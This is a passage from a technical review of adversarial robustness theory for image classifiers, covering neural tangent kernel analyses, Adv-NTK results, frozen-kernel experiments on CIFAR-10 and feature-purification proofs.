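Flat spots make the function steeper elsewhere. Suppose two neighbouring training inputs are one unit apart and have labels 0 and 1. A straight line between them has a slope of 1, but a cubic curve that is flat at both ends reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. Zhang and Li prove that too little regularization makes the steepest slope larger than in clean kernel regression in three settings: two nearby inputs, a quadratic kernel with perpendicular inputs, and general kernels with many inputs. In the first two settings,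 the clean error on new inputs is also larger, while a well-chosen λ makes both the steepest slope and the error smaller than in clean regression. These results don't require noisy labels, unlike Hou and colleagues' theorem about long training on clean data.

The two accounts agree that early stopping or another form of regularization helps, but they disagree about where adversarial training ends. For Fu and Wang it ends at the clean predictor, while for Zhang and Li it ends at one that is flatter at the training inputs and steeper between them. They disagree because Fu and Wang's training equation uses the kernel only at clean inputs, so it cannot flatten the function there. Their attack also stops working when the clean error reaches zero, because the squared loss then has no gradient to follow, whereas an attacker with a fixed radius can still raise the loss wherever the function has a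 slope.

Zhang and Li's account fits robust overfitting better, because the loss on perturbed training inputs usually keeps falling while robust test accuracy gets worse. If the network returned to the clean predictor, that training loss would probably rise again under a fixed-radius attack. But neither account explains why overfitted networks, such as the one in the CIFAR-10 run that Shi and colleagues cite, stay much more robust than clean-trained ones.

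Zhang and Li's own MNIST experiment has the same problem. They trained on 100 images of two digits, using 40 random perturbations of each image in place of an attack. For the digits 2 and 7, the squared test error was 0.1603 at the best λ and 0.1615 at the smallest λ, compared with 0.2149 without perturbations. The theory predicts that the smallest λ will do worse than clean regression, and Zhang and Li suspect that numerical problems explain the discrepancy.

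Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain robust overfitting outside the kernel setting. They prove that a two-layer convolutional network on structured data passes through three stages and ends by memorizing its training set robustly. They need a width on the order of nd, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10.

### Adv-NTK

Fu and Wang turn their formula into an algorithm for infinitely wide networks, which they call Adv-NTK. Instead of simulating adversarial training to find Ω, it chooses the entries of Ω directly. They draw 12,000 training images and split them into 10,000 that define the predictor and 2,000 for validation. The algorithm then works as follows:

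1. Compute the infinite-width kernel between the 10,000 images.
2. Set all entries of Ω to zero, so that the predictor outputs zero everywhere. There is one entry per image and class, which makes 100,000 in total.
3. Draw 128 validation images and perturb them with a 10-step PGD attack on the current predictor.
4. Compute the gradient of the squared error on these perturbed images with respect to the entries of Ω, rescale it to length one, and take a step against it.
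5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 50 steps are complete.

The kernel matrix has 100 million entries. Each update requires the exponential of a matrix this size for every class, and each exponential takes at least about 10¹² operations. Fu and Wang left out networks with global average pooling, a standard layer that averages each feature over the whole image, because these networks required too much computation.

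Adv-NTK builds its predictor from 10,000 unattacked images and uses attacked validation images to decide how long to train on each label, which makes it a form of early stopping. On CIFAR-10 each step has length 0.1, so 50 steps move Ω by at most 5, and a typical entry is at most about 0.016. The plain NTK predictor in the comparison corresponds to infinite training time.

That makes the comparison hard to interpret. A natural control would be the clean kernel predictor, stopped when it performs best on the same attacked validation images. Fu and Wang do not report this control, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the unequal entries of Ω and how much from stopping early.

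### Measured robust accuracy

The finite networks in the comparison have 512 neurons per layer if fully connected and 256 channels per layer if convolutional. They received 20,000 steps of standard adversarial training on all 12,000 images. SVHN is a data set of photographed house numbers. The figures are the percentages of test images that the network classifies correctly under a 10-step ℓ∞ PGD attack.

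| Data and architecture | Layers | NTK, 4/255 | Adv-NTK, 4/255 | Finite, 4/255 | NTK, 8/255 | Adv-NTK, 8/255 | Finite, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3 | 9.9 | 27.4 | 30.6 | 2.8 | 23.5 | 26.9 |
| | 5 | 16.2 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 21.1 |
| | 10 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 3 | 5.0 | 29.3 | 18.3 | 1.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
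| | 5 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 | 11.1 |
| | 10 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 10.0 |
| SVHN, fully connected | 3 | 18.4 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 9.3 | 21.7 | 19.6 |
| | 5 | 24.7 | 36.4 | 19.6 | 9.3 | 25.4 | 19.6 |
| | 10 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 19.6 | 11.6 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 3 | 7.2 | 22.8 | 57.1 | 2.9 | 20.2 | 34.9 |
| | 5 | 11.6 | 32.7 | 54.5 | 3.9 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| | 10 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 19.6 |

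Adv-NTK beats the plain NTK almost everywhere, often by more than 15 points. At 8/255, the plain NTK never clearly beats a classifier that assigns every image the same label, which scores 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 19.6% on SVHN.

Many of the finite networks have exactly those two scores, with no variation between runs, which means their training failed. Adv-NTK outperforms the 10-layer networks, and on SVHN it outperforms all the fully connected networks, but all of these networks are constant classifiers.

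Where the finite networks did learn, the infinite-width figures are poor predictions of their accuracy, although they are within 3.5 points for fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with three to five layers. For convolutional networks of the same depths at 4/255, Adv-NTK is 10 to 12 points too high on CIFAR-10 and 22 to 34 points too low on SVHN. Part of the CIFAR-10 error comes from robust overfitting, since the table gives the finite networks' accuracy at the end of training. Fu and Wang note that Adv-NTK could not match the best finite network seen during training, and they suggest that the nonlinearity of finite networks makes them more robust.

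After more than 200 passes over the data, the three-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network still had a robust accuracy of 26.9% at 8/255, compared with 2.8% for the plain NTK. This is consistent with Fu and Wang's degeneration theory, because patterns with small eigenvalues take very long to learn, but complete degeneration would then take far longer than an ordinary training run.

### The distance to the best networks

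The best network in CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a list of benchmark results, reaches 71.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The list has only three entries, so the current record may be higher. The best Adv-NTK result in the table at that radius is 26.8% under 10-step PGD, 44 points lower, and a stronger attack would probably widen the gap.

Architecture and data could account for most of this gap. A finite three-layer network trained on the same 12,000 images reached 26.9%, so infinite width does little harm in that setting. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* reports 50.3% for a 34-layer WideResNet trained on the standard CIFAR-10 training set alone, and 54.3% after adding a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. About 23 of the 44 points are therefore the difference between the small networks and the 34-layer network without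 the penalty. The other 21 are the difference between that network and the leading one, a 70-layer WideResNet. The top networks on this benchmark are also commonly trained on millions of synthetic images.

A better architecture alone does not close the gap. In Fu and Wang's experiments, a finite ResNet-18 trained on 12,000 images without data augmentation ended at 15.1%, and Adv-NTK with a similar architecture reached 21.5%. Nobody seems to have run Adv-NTK on the full training set with a competitive architecture, so it remains unknown how much keeping the kernel fixed reduces robust accuracy.

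### Perturbing the features

In all these methods the attacker has to search for the worst input, and PGD may miss it. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid this search by letting the adversary perturb the features instead of the input. Every kernel predictor is linear in some features Φ(x), so that f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩. For the NTK, these features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The adversary can add any vector of length up to δ to Φ(x).

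This changes the output by at most δ‖f‖, and the adversary can always achieve that change in either direction. The worst squared error is therefore exactly

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

The adversarial loss averaged over the training set is convex in f, so every local minimum is global. Ribeiro and colleagues minimize it by repeated kernel ridge regression, which minimizes a sum of squared errors plus a penalty on ‖f‖². Each round uses the previous solution f to give each example (x, y) a weight of 1 + δ‖f‖/|y − f(x)|, and updates the penalty in a similar way. With n training examples, a round takes about n³ operations, and a few rounds usually suffice.

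The solution can also bound the training loss under ordinary input attacks, without any PGD search. If no allowed change to the input moves the features further than δ, the loss under the feature attack is at least as large as the loss under the input attack. The bound does not extend to robust accuracy on new inputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues derive matching radii for several common kernels, but not for the NTK. For the two-layer ReLU kernel given earlier, moving an input of length one by a small distance r moves its features by about √(r/π + r²), which is 0.14 for r = 0.05 and 0.04 for r = 0.005. The feature adversary therefore needs a large radius to cover even small input changes, and most of its perturbed feature vectors do not correspond to any input. Training against it may smooth the predictor more than necessary.

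Adversarial training against a weak enough feature adversary returns exactly the clean minimum-norm interpolant, f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ). Missing label i by a small amount u raises the average error by u/n and lowers δ‖f‖ by at most δ|cᵢ|u/‖f‖. If δ is below ‖f‖/(n|cᵢ|) for every example i, missing a label never lowers the sum of the two terms. For labels of ±1 and nearly perpendicular features, this threshold is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. Covering r = 0.05 requires δ = 0.14, which is well above the threshold.

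Ribeiro and colleagues also recommend a δ proportional to 1/√n, but they use the adversary mainly as a regularizer for clean data. This δ does not have to depend on the noise level, whereas the best penalty in kernel ridge regression does. With this δ and constants set to 1, their bound on the clean squared error at the training inputs is about 32σR/√n, where σ is the size of the noise and R is the kernel norm of the target. For σ = R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.32.

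## What the measured kernel shows in finite networks

Experimenters can compute the empirical NTK of a finite network throughout training to check whether it stays fixed. In very wide two-layer networks trained on clean data, the fixed kernel describes the network well enough that an attack computed from the kernel alone also fools the network. In convolutional networks of ordinary size, the kernel changes a lot within a few epochs, and the robustness of a classifier built on it depends on when the experimenter freezes the kernel.

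### An attack computed before training

For a label y of ±1 and an ℓ∞ radius r, the training-free attack on the kernel predictor f_t moves an input x to

x′ = x − y · r · sign(∇f_t(x)).

Tsilivis and Kempe compared this attack with the usual one, which uses the gradient of the trained network itself. Their two-layer ReLU networks had 1,000 or 10,000 hidden neurons. They trained the hidden weights with squared loss, on the ten MNIST digits and on the cars and planes in CIFAR-10. The attack radius was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

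They first measured the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the network and the kernel predictor, which is 1 if they point the same way. On MNIST it stayed above about 0.7 throughout training, while two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. If the coordinates of the two gradients behave like correlated normal variables and the output is nearly linear, a similarity of 0.7 gives the kernel attack about 70% of the effect of an attack that uses the network's own gradient. The kernel attack at radius 0.3 is then about as strong as the network-gradient attack at radius 0.21.

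On cars and planes, the network's robust accuracy fell similarly under both attacks during training and eventually reached zero. On MNIST, it was below 2% under both attacks at every epoch shown. This is a weak test, because at a radius of 0.3 even a much weaker attack would probably defeat a network trained on clean images. The similarity of the gradients is better evidence that the kernel describes the network.

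For the comparison, Tsilivis and Kempe matched the network's training time to the kernel's by hand at epoch 1,000 and scaled the other epochs from there. They also subtracted the network's initial output from their measurements. Their starting weights were small, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but at r = 0.3 an adversary could still change the initial output on an MNIST image by roughly 1.3, more than the difference between the labels 0 and 1. The agreement therefore holds for the learned part of the network and might be worse for the whole network.

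Networks with different random starting weights all had gradients close to the kernel's. This may explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with the same architecture.

The starting kernel is a much poorer guide to practical networks. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) built a classifier on the kernel of a ResNet-18 at its random starting weights and made adversarial examples for it, none of which fooled the fully trained ResNet-18. The classifier had a clean accuracy of only 34%, so a better fit to the same kernel might produce examples that transfer somewhat. But the result does not support using the starting kernel to explain adversarial examples in such networks.

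### Features from eigenvectors

The kernel matrix K(X,X) has n eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. With zero initial output, the predictor at the end of training is the sum of n functions,

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (vᵢ·Y) · K(x,X)vᵢ / λᵢ.

Tsilivis and Kempe call each of these functions a feature. Each one extends a pattern of values on the training set to new inputs. They measured a feature's usefulness as its clean accuracy on held-out images when used alone as the classifier, and its robustness as its accuracy under a one-step attack on that feature.

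They did this for the infinite-width kernels of several fully connected and convolutional architectures. The robust features were mostly those with the largest eigenvalues. Many other features predicted the class better than chance but had almost no accuracy under attack. The leading features looked similar across architectures. On a picture of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth seemed to represent horizontal edges, while the useful but non-robust features looked like noise.

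The kernel norm gives a reason to expect this order. The function K(x,X)vᵢ/λᵢ takes the values vᵢ at the training inputs and has kernel norm 1/√λᵢ. A perturbation changes a function by at most the function's kernel norm times the distance the perturbation moves Φ(x), the vector of weight derivatives. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, the bound for its function is therefore ten times larger. This is only an upper bound on sensitivity, but *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) proves that features with larger eigenvalues are more robust, and uses projections onto leading directions as a defence at test time.

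Training fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, so the predictor learns robust features before useful but fragile ones. Clean accuracy can keep rising while robust accuracy falls, even if every label is correct. Early stopping may therefore help robustness for a reason unrelated to the noisy labels in the theorems of Hou and colleagues.

### Robust features are not enough

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether a clean-trained predictor that mixes robust and fragile features can be made robust by deleting the fragile ones. They ranked the features by robustness and built predictors from the most robust ones, keeping up to 30. On cars and planes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, no number of features gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. They conclude that some change to the training data, such as adversarial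 training, is probably necessary.

A predictor that combines robust features can still be fragile. Suppose the correct class is +1, two features output +1, and a third outputs −1. An adversary who can move each output by 0.5 cannot change any single feature's prediction. But the three outputs sum to 1, so if one perturbation lowers them all by 0.5, the sum falls to −0.5 and the combined prediction flips. The problem is more serious on MNIST, where no single feature classified much more than 30% of the digits correctly, so an accurate predictor has to combine many features.

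The experiment is also a narrow test of what a fixed kernel can do, because it either keeps a feature at full weight or removes it. Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK instead adjusts how far training goes on each label, and it did get some robust accuracy from fixed kernels.

### The kernel during adversarial training

Tsilivis and Kempe then moved outside the lazy regime and tracked the empirical NTK of ordinary convolutional networks over 200 epochs, using a single batch of a few hundred images to compute the kernel matrix. The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers with 32 to 128 channels, and the MNIST network was smaller. They compared standard training with adversarial training against a 20-step PGD attack, at the same radii as before and with a constant learning rate.

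To compare two kernel matrices they used the distance

1 − Tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ · ‖K₂‖),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the matrices, so it measures how far the kernel has rotated and ignores its size.

The kernel rotated quickly at first and then more slowly in both standard and adversarial training. It rotated further in adversarial training but settled after a few epochs, much sooner than in standard training.

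The kernel also grew far less during adversarial training than during standard training. On MNIST, its largest entries were about 120 at the start, 10,000 after adversarial training and 150,000 after standard training. Tsilivis and Kempe find this unsurprising, because the kernel measures similarity and a robust classifier should treat two images as similar less readily. But size alone cannot make a kernel predictor robust. Doubling K doubles K(x,X) and halves K(X,X)⁻¹, so the minimum-norm interpolant stays the same. If the learned kernel is the source of robustness, the robustness must come from the kernel's rotation.

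They also tracked how much of the kernel lies in its leading directions by dividing the sum of its 20 largest squared eigenvalues by the sum of all its squared eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10 this share was higher under adversarial training and stayed higher. Since the leading features of fixed kernels are the robust ones, they infer that adversarial training makes the network depend more on its most robust features. This extrapolation is plausible, but they did not test the robustness of the learned kernel's individual features. On MNIST the share was above 98% under every kind of training, which leaves little room for a difference.

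Loo and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They measured the effective rank, which is high when the eigenvalues are spread evenly, and found it higher under adversarial training. Both findings can be true, because the top-20 share uses squared eigenvalues, which gives the largest ones much more weight. A kernel with 50 equal eigenvalues has an effective rank of 50, and its top 20 account for 40% of the squared total. A kernel with one eigenvalue of 20 and 480 eigenvalues of 1/6 has an effective rank of about 230, yet its top 20 account for 97%.

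A kernel that stops changing suggests that the rest of training is nearly linear. Tsilivis and Kempe tested this by replacing the CIFAR-10 network with its linearized version after 0, 25 or 50 epochs and continuing adversarial training. Training stagnated compared with the full network, though it did not collapse. Even clean accuracy rose only slightly above 40% when they linearized at the start and somewhat above 50% when they linearized after 50 epochs, compared with about 60% without linearization. The kernel's early rotation therefore accounts for much of the network's gains, but later changes also contribute.

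### Training on a frozen kernel

Two different kernels can be equally robust, so Loo and colleagues tested the learned kernels directly. They trained ResNet-18 networks for up to 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, using an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for the adversarial perturbations. Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs, but the two final forms were different. When training switched from clean to perturbed images at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, though much less than in the first epochs. The kernel from standard training is thus closer to the adversarial kernel than to the initial one.

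For the test, they stopped training at some weights w_t, froze the slopes there and trained the classifier

f_c(x; w) = ∇f(x; w_t)·(w − w_t)

for another 100 epochs. They call this centered training. It is the linearized network around w_t without the constant term f(x; w_t), so it outputs zero when the second stage begins. The classifier inherits the kernel of the first stage but none of its predictions.

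The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at radius 4/255 under PGD, averaged over three runs. The first stage lasted 100 epochs, except in the rows for random weights.

| Source of the frozen kernel | Second stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | clean | 34.1% | 0.0% |
| Random starting weights | adversarial | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Standard training | clean | 85.1% | 41.4% |
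| Standard training | adversarial | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Adversarial training | clean | 79.7% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial training | adversarial | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | none | 81.6% | 51.8% |

The fifth row is the most direct evidence that the kernel itself can make a classifier robust. The second stage of training used only clean images and started from zero output, yet the resulting classifier was slightly more robust under PGD than the adversarially trained network that supplied the kernel. With a kernel taken after only 10 epochs of adversarial training, robust accuracy reached 62.1%.

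In the third row, a network with standard training has almost no robust accuracy, but a classifier built on its final kernel reached 41.4%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. Loo and colleagues attribute this gap to the timing of the fitting. A network's output is the sum of small changes made throughout training, each using the kernel at that moment. Most of the fitting happens early, when the errors are large and the kernel is not yet robust. By about epoch 30 the network has nearly fitted its training data, so the better kernel it has by then contributes little. Centered training discards the early contributions and fits the data again with the late kernel.

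The pattern was similar at a radius of 8/255. Clean training gave 49.2% robust accuracy on the adversarial kernel and 32.3% on the standard kernel, while ordinary adversarial training gave 35.8%.

The first six rows use the same architecture, linear second stage and type of attack, so the differences between kernels show that the learned features matter. The size of the effect is less certain, because poor optimization is partly responsible for the random kernel's failure. The fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks do much better on CIFAR-10 in clean accuracy and, with Adv-NTK, in robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 kernel at random weights would probably also do better than 34% and 0% if one solved for the end point exactly.

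The results also show that a model linear in its weights can be accurate on CIFAR-10 once it has a learned kernel. Kernel theory is therefore more realistic for the later part of adversarial training than for the beginning. However, the theorems about random initial kernels do not automatically apply to the learned kernel, because it depends on the training data and has no known formula.

### Changes after the learning rate falls

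Loo and colleagues stopped the first stage at epoch 100, and Tsilivis and Kempe kept the learning rate constant. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) followed a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs at a radius of 8/255. It used a common schedule that cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then hardly moved until epoch 100. After the first cut it began to change sharply again and kept changing until the end.

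Late training is therefore not always nearly linear. On this schedule the kernel changes least in the middle of training, and a theory that fixes it at epoch 30 misses any changes after epoch 100. If robust accuracy falls in that last phase, this also limits the kernel explanations of robust overfitting, which assume a fixed kernel throughout.

The longer runs also change the result on effective rank, which was higher under adversarial training only during the first 100 epochs. By the end, networks from standard and PGD training had similar values, so Li and colleagues conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness.

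The papers disagree about when different training methods produce different kernels. Li and colleagues find that the kernels are the same in the early phase and diverge only after the learning rate falls, whereas Loo and colleagues find distinct kernels within the first epochs. The difference may be one of degree, since Loo and colleagues also find the two kernels fairly close. The papers also used different radii and learning rates.

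Li and colleagues used the quiet phase to save time by training on clean images first and switching to adversarial training later, without freezing anything. They used TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting.

| Epochs of clean training before the switch | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
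| 0 | 18,000 s | 81.9% | 55.2% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 81.2% | 54.2% | 49.0% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 81.4% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| 150 | 8,250 s | 77.3% | 49.4% | 43.6% |

A network can evidently gain most of its robustness in the second half of training, building on features learned from clean images. But starting with clean training gave no improvement. Loo and colleagues had suggested that their 76.2% might arise because clean training finds the global structure of the data before adversarial training fits the local structure. If that order were enough, one would expect at least a small gain in these runs, although their kernel was free to change.

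Li and colleagues also compared several distributions of starting weights. The networks ended with different kernels but similar accuracy. The distance between two kernels therefore does not measure how much their robustness differs.

### Normalization

Batch normalization layers in ResNets rescale the signals in each channel using their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images, while at test time the network normally uses running averages collected during training. Li and colleagues removed the running averages, so the network used the current batch's statistics at test time too. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust test accuracy dropped. They attribute the drop to the attack changing the batch statistics along with the images.

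Without running averages, the prediction for one image also depends on the other images in the batch. An adversary who perturbs the whole batch can then influence each prediction through those other images too, so this attack problem differs from the one in the theorems.

Loo and colleagues found that normalization also matters for frozen kernels. When they let the normalization running averages change during centered training on the 10-epoch adversarial kernel, clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 30.8% and robust accuracy from 62.1% to 19.5%. Yet the kernel distance measured on 500 training images was only 0.0012, a rotation of about 3 degrees. A small distance on those images therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier behaves the same way, particularly on perturbed inputs.

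One well-known failure, catastrophic overfitting, is visible in the kernel. Networks adversarially trained with the one-step attack sometimes suddenly lose their robustness to stronger attacks. Li and colleagues found that the kernel of such a network on adversarial examples resembled that of a network with standard training. On MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe found that the share of the leading eigenvalues fell below its level in standard training when they used the one-step attack, and they suspect that catastrophic overfitting was the cause.

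### Whether PGD was strong enough

The 76.2% robust accuracy in the frozen-kernel experiment is less than 9 points below the same classifier's clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 30 points for ordinary adversarial training. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against centered or linearized ones.

PGD may be much weaker against a frozen ReLU kernel than against an ordinary network, so the measured robustness may be too high. Unlike an ordinary ReLU network, its linearized version jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient that PGD follows does not include these jumps. Their total effect can be large. In the two-layer ReLU kernel given earlier, when a perturbation of 0.05 moves the features of an input of length one, switching neurons account for about 86% of the squared distance.

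One of Loo and colleagues' controls fits this suspicion. Starting from the 10-epoch adversarial kernel, they trained the ordinary network on clean images at a very low learning rate and subtracted its output at w_t. The resulting classifier is close to the centered one but has no jumps. Its clean accuracy was almost the same (82.1%), but its robust accuracy was 45.0% instead of 62.1%. They attribute the lower robust accuracy to the kernel, which rotated by about 10 degrees, and conclude that freezing the kernel is necessary. The same difference would also appear if the attack were more effective on the continuous network.

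Loo and colleagues' transfer tests have the same ambiguity. Adversarial examples made for centered classifiers were far less effective against the ordinary trained network than examples made for linearized networks that kept the constant term. They infer that centered classifiers use different features, but the examples would also transfer badly if PGD finds only poor adversarial examples for centered classifiers.

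PGD has some use against these classifiers. It reduced accuracy to 0% on the random kernel, and on the standard kernel it showed a 35-point difference between clean and adversarial second stages. However, that difference may be misleading, because training against PGD can make a model resist PGD while leaving it vulnerable to other attacks. This objection applies most strongly to the 76.2% figure. The 55.5% from clean training on the adversarial kernel is more reliable because its second stage didn't train against an attack, although the jumps could still inflate it.

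Running PGD for longer would probably not settle the matter. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered the robust accuracy of Li and colleagues' fully adversarially trained network by only 0.4 points, while AutoAttack lowered it by 4.7. One of AutoAttack's four components uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients, so it could find failures caused by the jumps. Another useful test would be to attack centered classifiers with examples made for ordinary networks, the reverse of the published transfer test. Until someone runs such tests, the ordering of the random and learned kernels seems more reliable than the robust accuracies.

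### Varying the output scale

The frozen-kernel experiments change the kernel and then hold it fixed. A more direct test of whether feature learning matters would be to multiply the network's output by a factor α, as Chizat and colleagues did, and measure robust accuracy as α increases from small values (feature learning) to large ones (lazy training). No one seems to have published this experiment.

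Loo and colleagues froze the kernel at different epochs. Under standard training, the centered classifier became more robust the later they froze it, and levelled off as the kernel's change slowed. Wang and colleagues varied how far the neurons could move, and robust accuracy on the digits 0 and 1 jumped when that distance was about 25/√m. Dohmatob and Bietti compare the lazy and fully trained regimes mathematically, but they assume quadratic targets and unlimited data.

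*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) compares four common methods for drawing the starting weights. On MNIST the trained networks had similar clean accuracy, but under PGD at a radius of 0.1 the best and worst differed by around 60 percentage points. Large starting weights make the initial output steeper and training lazier. Either effect could contribute to the gap, but the methods also differ in ways other than scale, so the result cannot separate these causes. Li and colleagues saw no comparable effect in ResNet-18, perhaps because batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights before it.

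*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) varies the starting weights of deep linear networks to move continuously between the lazy and feature-learning regimes. The feature-learning solutions were the most robust to random noise in the weights. This is only weak evidence about robustness to an adversary who changes the inputs.

A sweep over α would need the initial output to be zero at every α. Otherwise, lazy networks would look fragile merely because of the random function they start from. For a fair comparison, the sweep would also have to match the networks on clean accuracy or report how many correctly classified images remain correct under attack, because clean accuracy falls as training becomes lazier and robust accuracy can never exceed it. The theory is also incomplete, since Hou and colleagues list the case of a changing kernel among the open problems for their results.

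## Proofs of robustness that rely on learned features

A few theorems cover training in which the hidden weights move far from their random start and the kernel changes completely. These theorems need strong assumptions about the data, because proving them requires working out which features the network learns. Depending on the data, the learned features can make the network robust or leave it fragile even though a robust network exists.

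### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study inputs of the form

x = Mz + noise.

The columns M₁, …, M_d of the matrix M are perpendicular unit vectors and are the true features of the data. The vector z gives the strength of each feature. Only about k of its d entries are nonzero, with k below √d, and their sizes are between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ, where the coefficients cⱼ have similar sizes. This model, known as sparse coding, is a common description of images, text and speech.

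Without noise, a linear classifier that computes Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ is always right on clean inputs. But because it sums all d coordinates, an adversary can change the sign by shifting each one slightly, with an ℓ2 perturbation of length about 1/√d. A robust classifier first sets every coordinate smaller than 1/(2√k) to zero. An adversary with a radius r below that threshold cannot make an absent feature count, and can change the sum over the k present features by at most about r√k. This classifier withstands perturbations of length up to order 1/√k, which is the best possible. For d = 1,000,000, k = 145 and inputs of length about 1, the linear classifier fails at a perturbation length of about 0.001 and the robust one at about 0.083.

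A ReLU network can compute the robust classifier if each neuron points along one feature and has a suitable threshold. Clean training almost finds this network. It starts from tiny random weights, with slightly more than d neurons. Some neurons happen to start a little closer to one feature than to the others, and training amplifies this lead until they have roughly the form

w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/d) · Σᵢ cᵢMᵢ, with i running over the other features.

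Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum a dense mixture. It accumulates because the direction Σᵢ cᵢMᵢ correlates with the label on average, so every gradient step adds a little of it. A clean input contains only about k features, so the mixture contributes almost nothing to the neuron's response. A perturbation of length r along the mixture changes the response by about rk/√d, which is √d times as much per unit length as on a clean input. The changes in the neurons for the k features present add up to about rk²/√d. By this rough estimate, the network fails at a radius of √d/k², or 0.048 in the example.

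The theorem confirms that as d grows, clean test accuracy approaches 100% while robust accuracy at a radius slightly below 1/√k approaches zero. This happens even with unlimited data and weight decay, so overfitting is not the cause. The attack direction depends only on the data, which could explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

Adversarial training then continues from the clean-trained network with a one-step attack. The perturbed inputs correlate with the dense mixtures, so gradient descent now removes those mixtures. Robust accuracy on new inputs approaches 100% against every perturbation within the radius, not only the one-step attack used in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call this purifying features rather than learning new ones because the weights change by a vanishing fraction of their length.

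The gain in radius is modest at realistic sizes, at most from 0.048 to 0.083 in the example. For ℓ∞ attacks the proved gap is wider, from about 1/k² to 1/k^1.75, which is a factor of 3.5 for k = 145. The training procedure is also somewhat artificial, since a fixed schedule raises the thresholds and the output weights never change.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 support parts of the account. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a ResNet-34 reached 45.7% robust accuracy when adversarial training started from random weights and 46.0% when it started from a clean-trained network. Adversarial training also left neurons closely aligned with their clean-trained versions, but Allen-Zhu and Li stopped it early in this test because longer training can change individual neurons much more. When they froze the early layers at adversarially trained weights and trained the later layers on clean images, robust accuracy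 was 0%. Robust early features are therefore not enough if clean training can add fragile components in later layers.

### The lower bound for the network's own kernel

Allen-Zhu and Li also argue that the NTK of their network at random weights cannot reach the same robustness, however one trains it. They consider all predictors of the form

p(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ·x) · sᵢ(x),

where sᵢ(x) depends only on whether neuron i is active and the vectors vᵢ are arbitrary. These predictors have no initial output, so the argument does not use the random function that Wang and colleagues attack in lazy networks. It assumes that M is the identity, that the inputs contain no noise, that the hidden weights are Gaussian and that the width is at most d^C for some constant C. The claim is that an ℓ∞ adversary can raise the error on new inputs to about 50%.

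The idea is easiest to see for a linear predictor. The inputs z and −z are equally likely and have opposite labels. An adversary can add a shift δ that moves every coordinate by r in the direction that raises the output. If the coefficients have size one, δ adds rd to the output, which exceeds the clean output's size of about 1 once r is well above 1/d. The predictor then gives the same answer at z + δ and −z + δ, so it is wrong at one of them. The proof extends this to the NTK by showing that p is close to a polynomial of fixed degree after a little random smoothing of the input.

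However, the printed formula for the NTK seems to contain a sign error. Each neuron is a symmetric pair,

max(w·x − b, 0) − max(−w·x − b, 0),

and both halves contribute to the weight gradient with the same sign, but the formula subtracts one from the other. The resulting predictors all satisfy p(−x) = p(x). They misclassify half of the clean inputs, so the stated bound holds trivially. With the correct sign and b = 0, the predictor is exactly linear and the simple argument applies. For other thresholds the proof looks repairable, but as printed it does not establish the bound for the network's actual kernel.

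A repaired theorem would still apply only when d is extremely large. With the constants in the proof, the kernel fails at radii above d^(−1/200,000), while the guarantee for the adversarially trained network holds only up to a radius of about k^(−1.75). These ranges overlap only if k is below d^(1/350,000), so even with two active features, d would have to exceed 10^105,000. The constants are surely very loose, and the true separation may begin at much smaller d.

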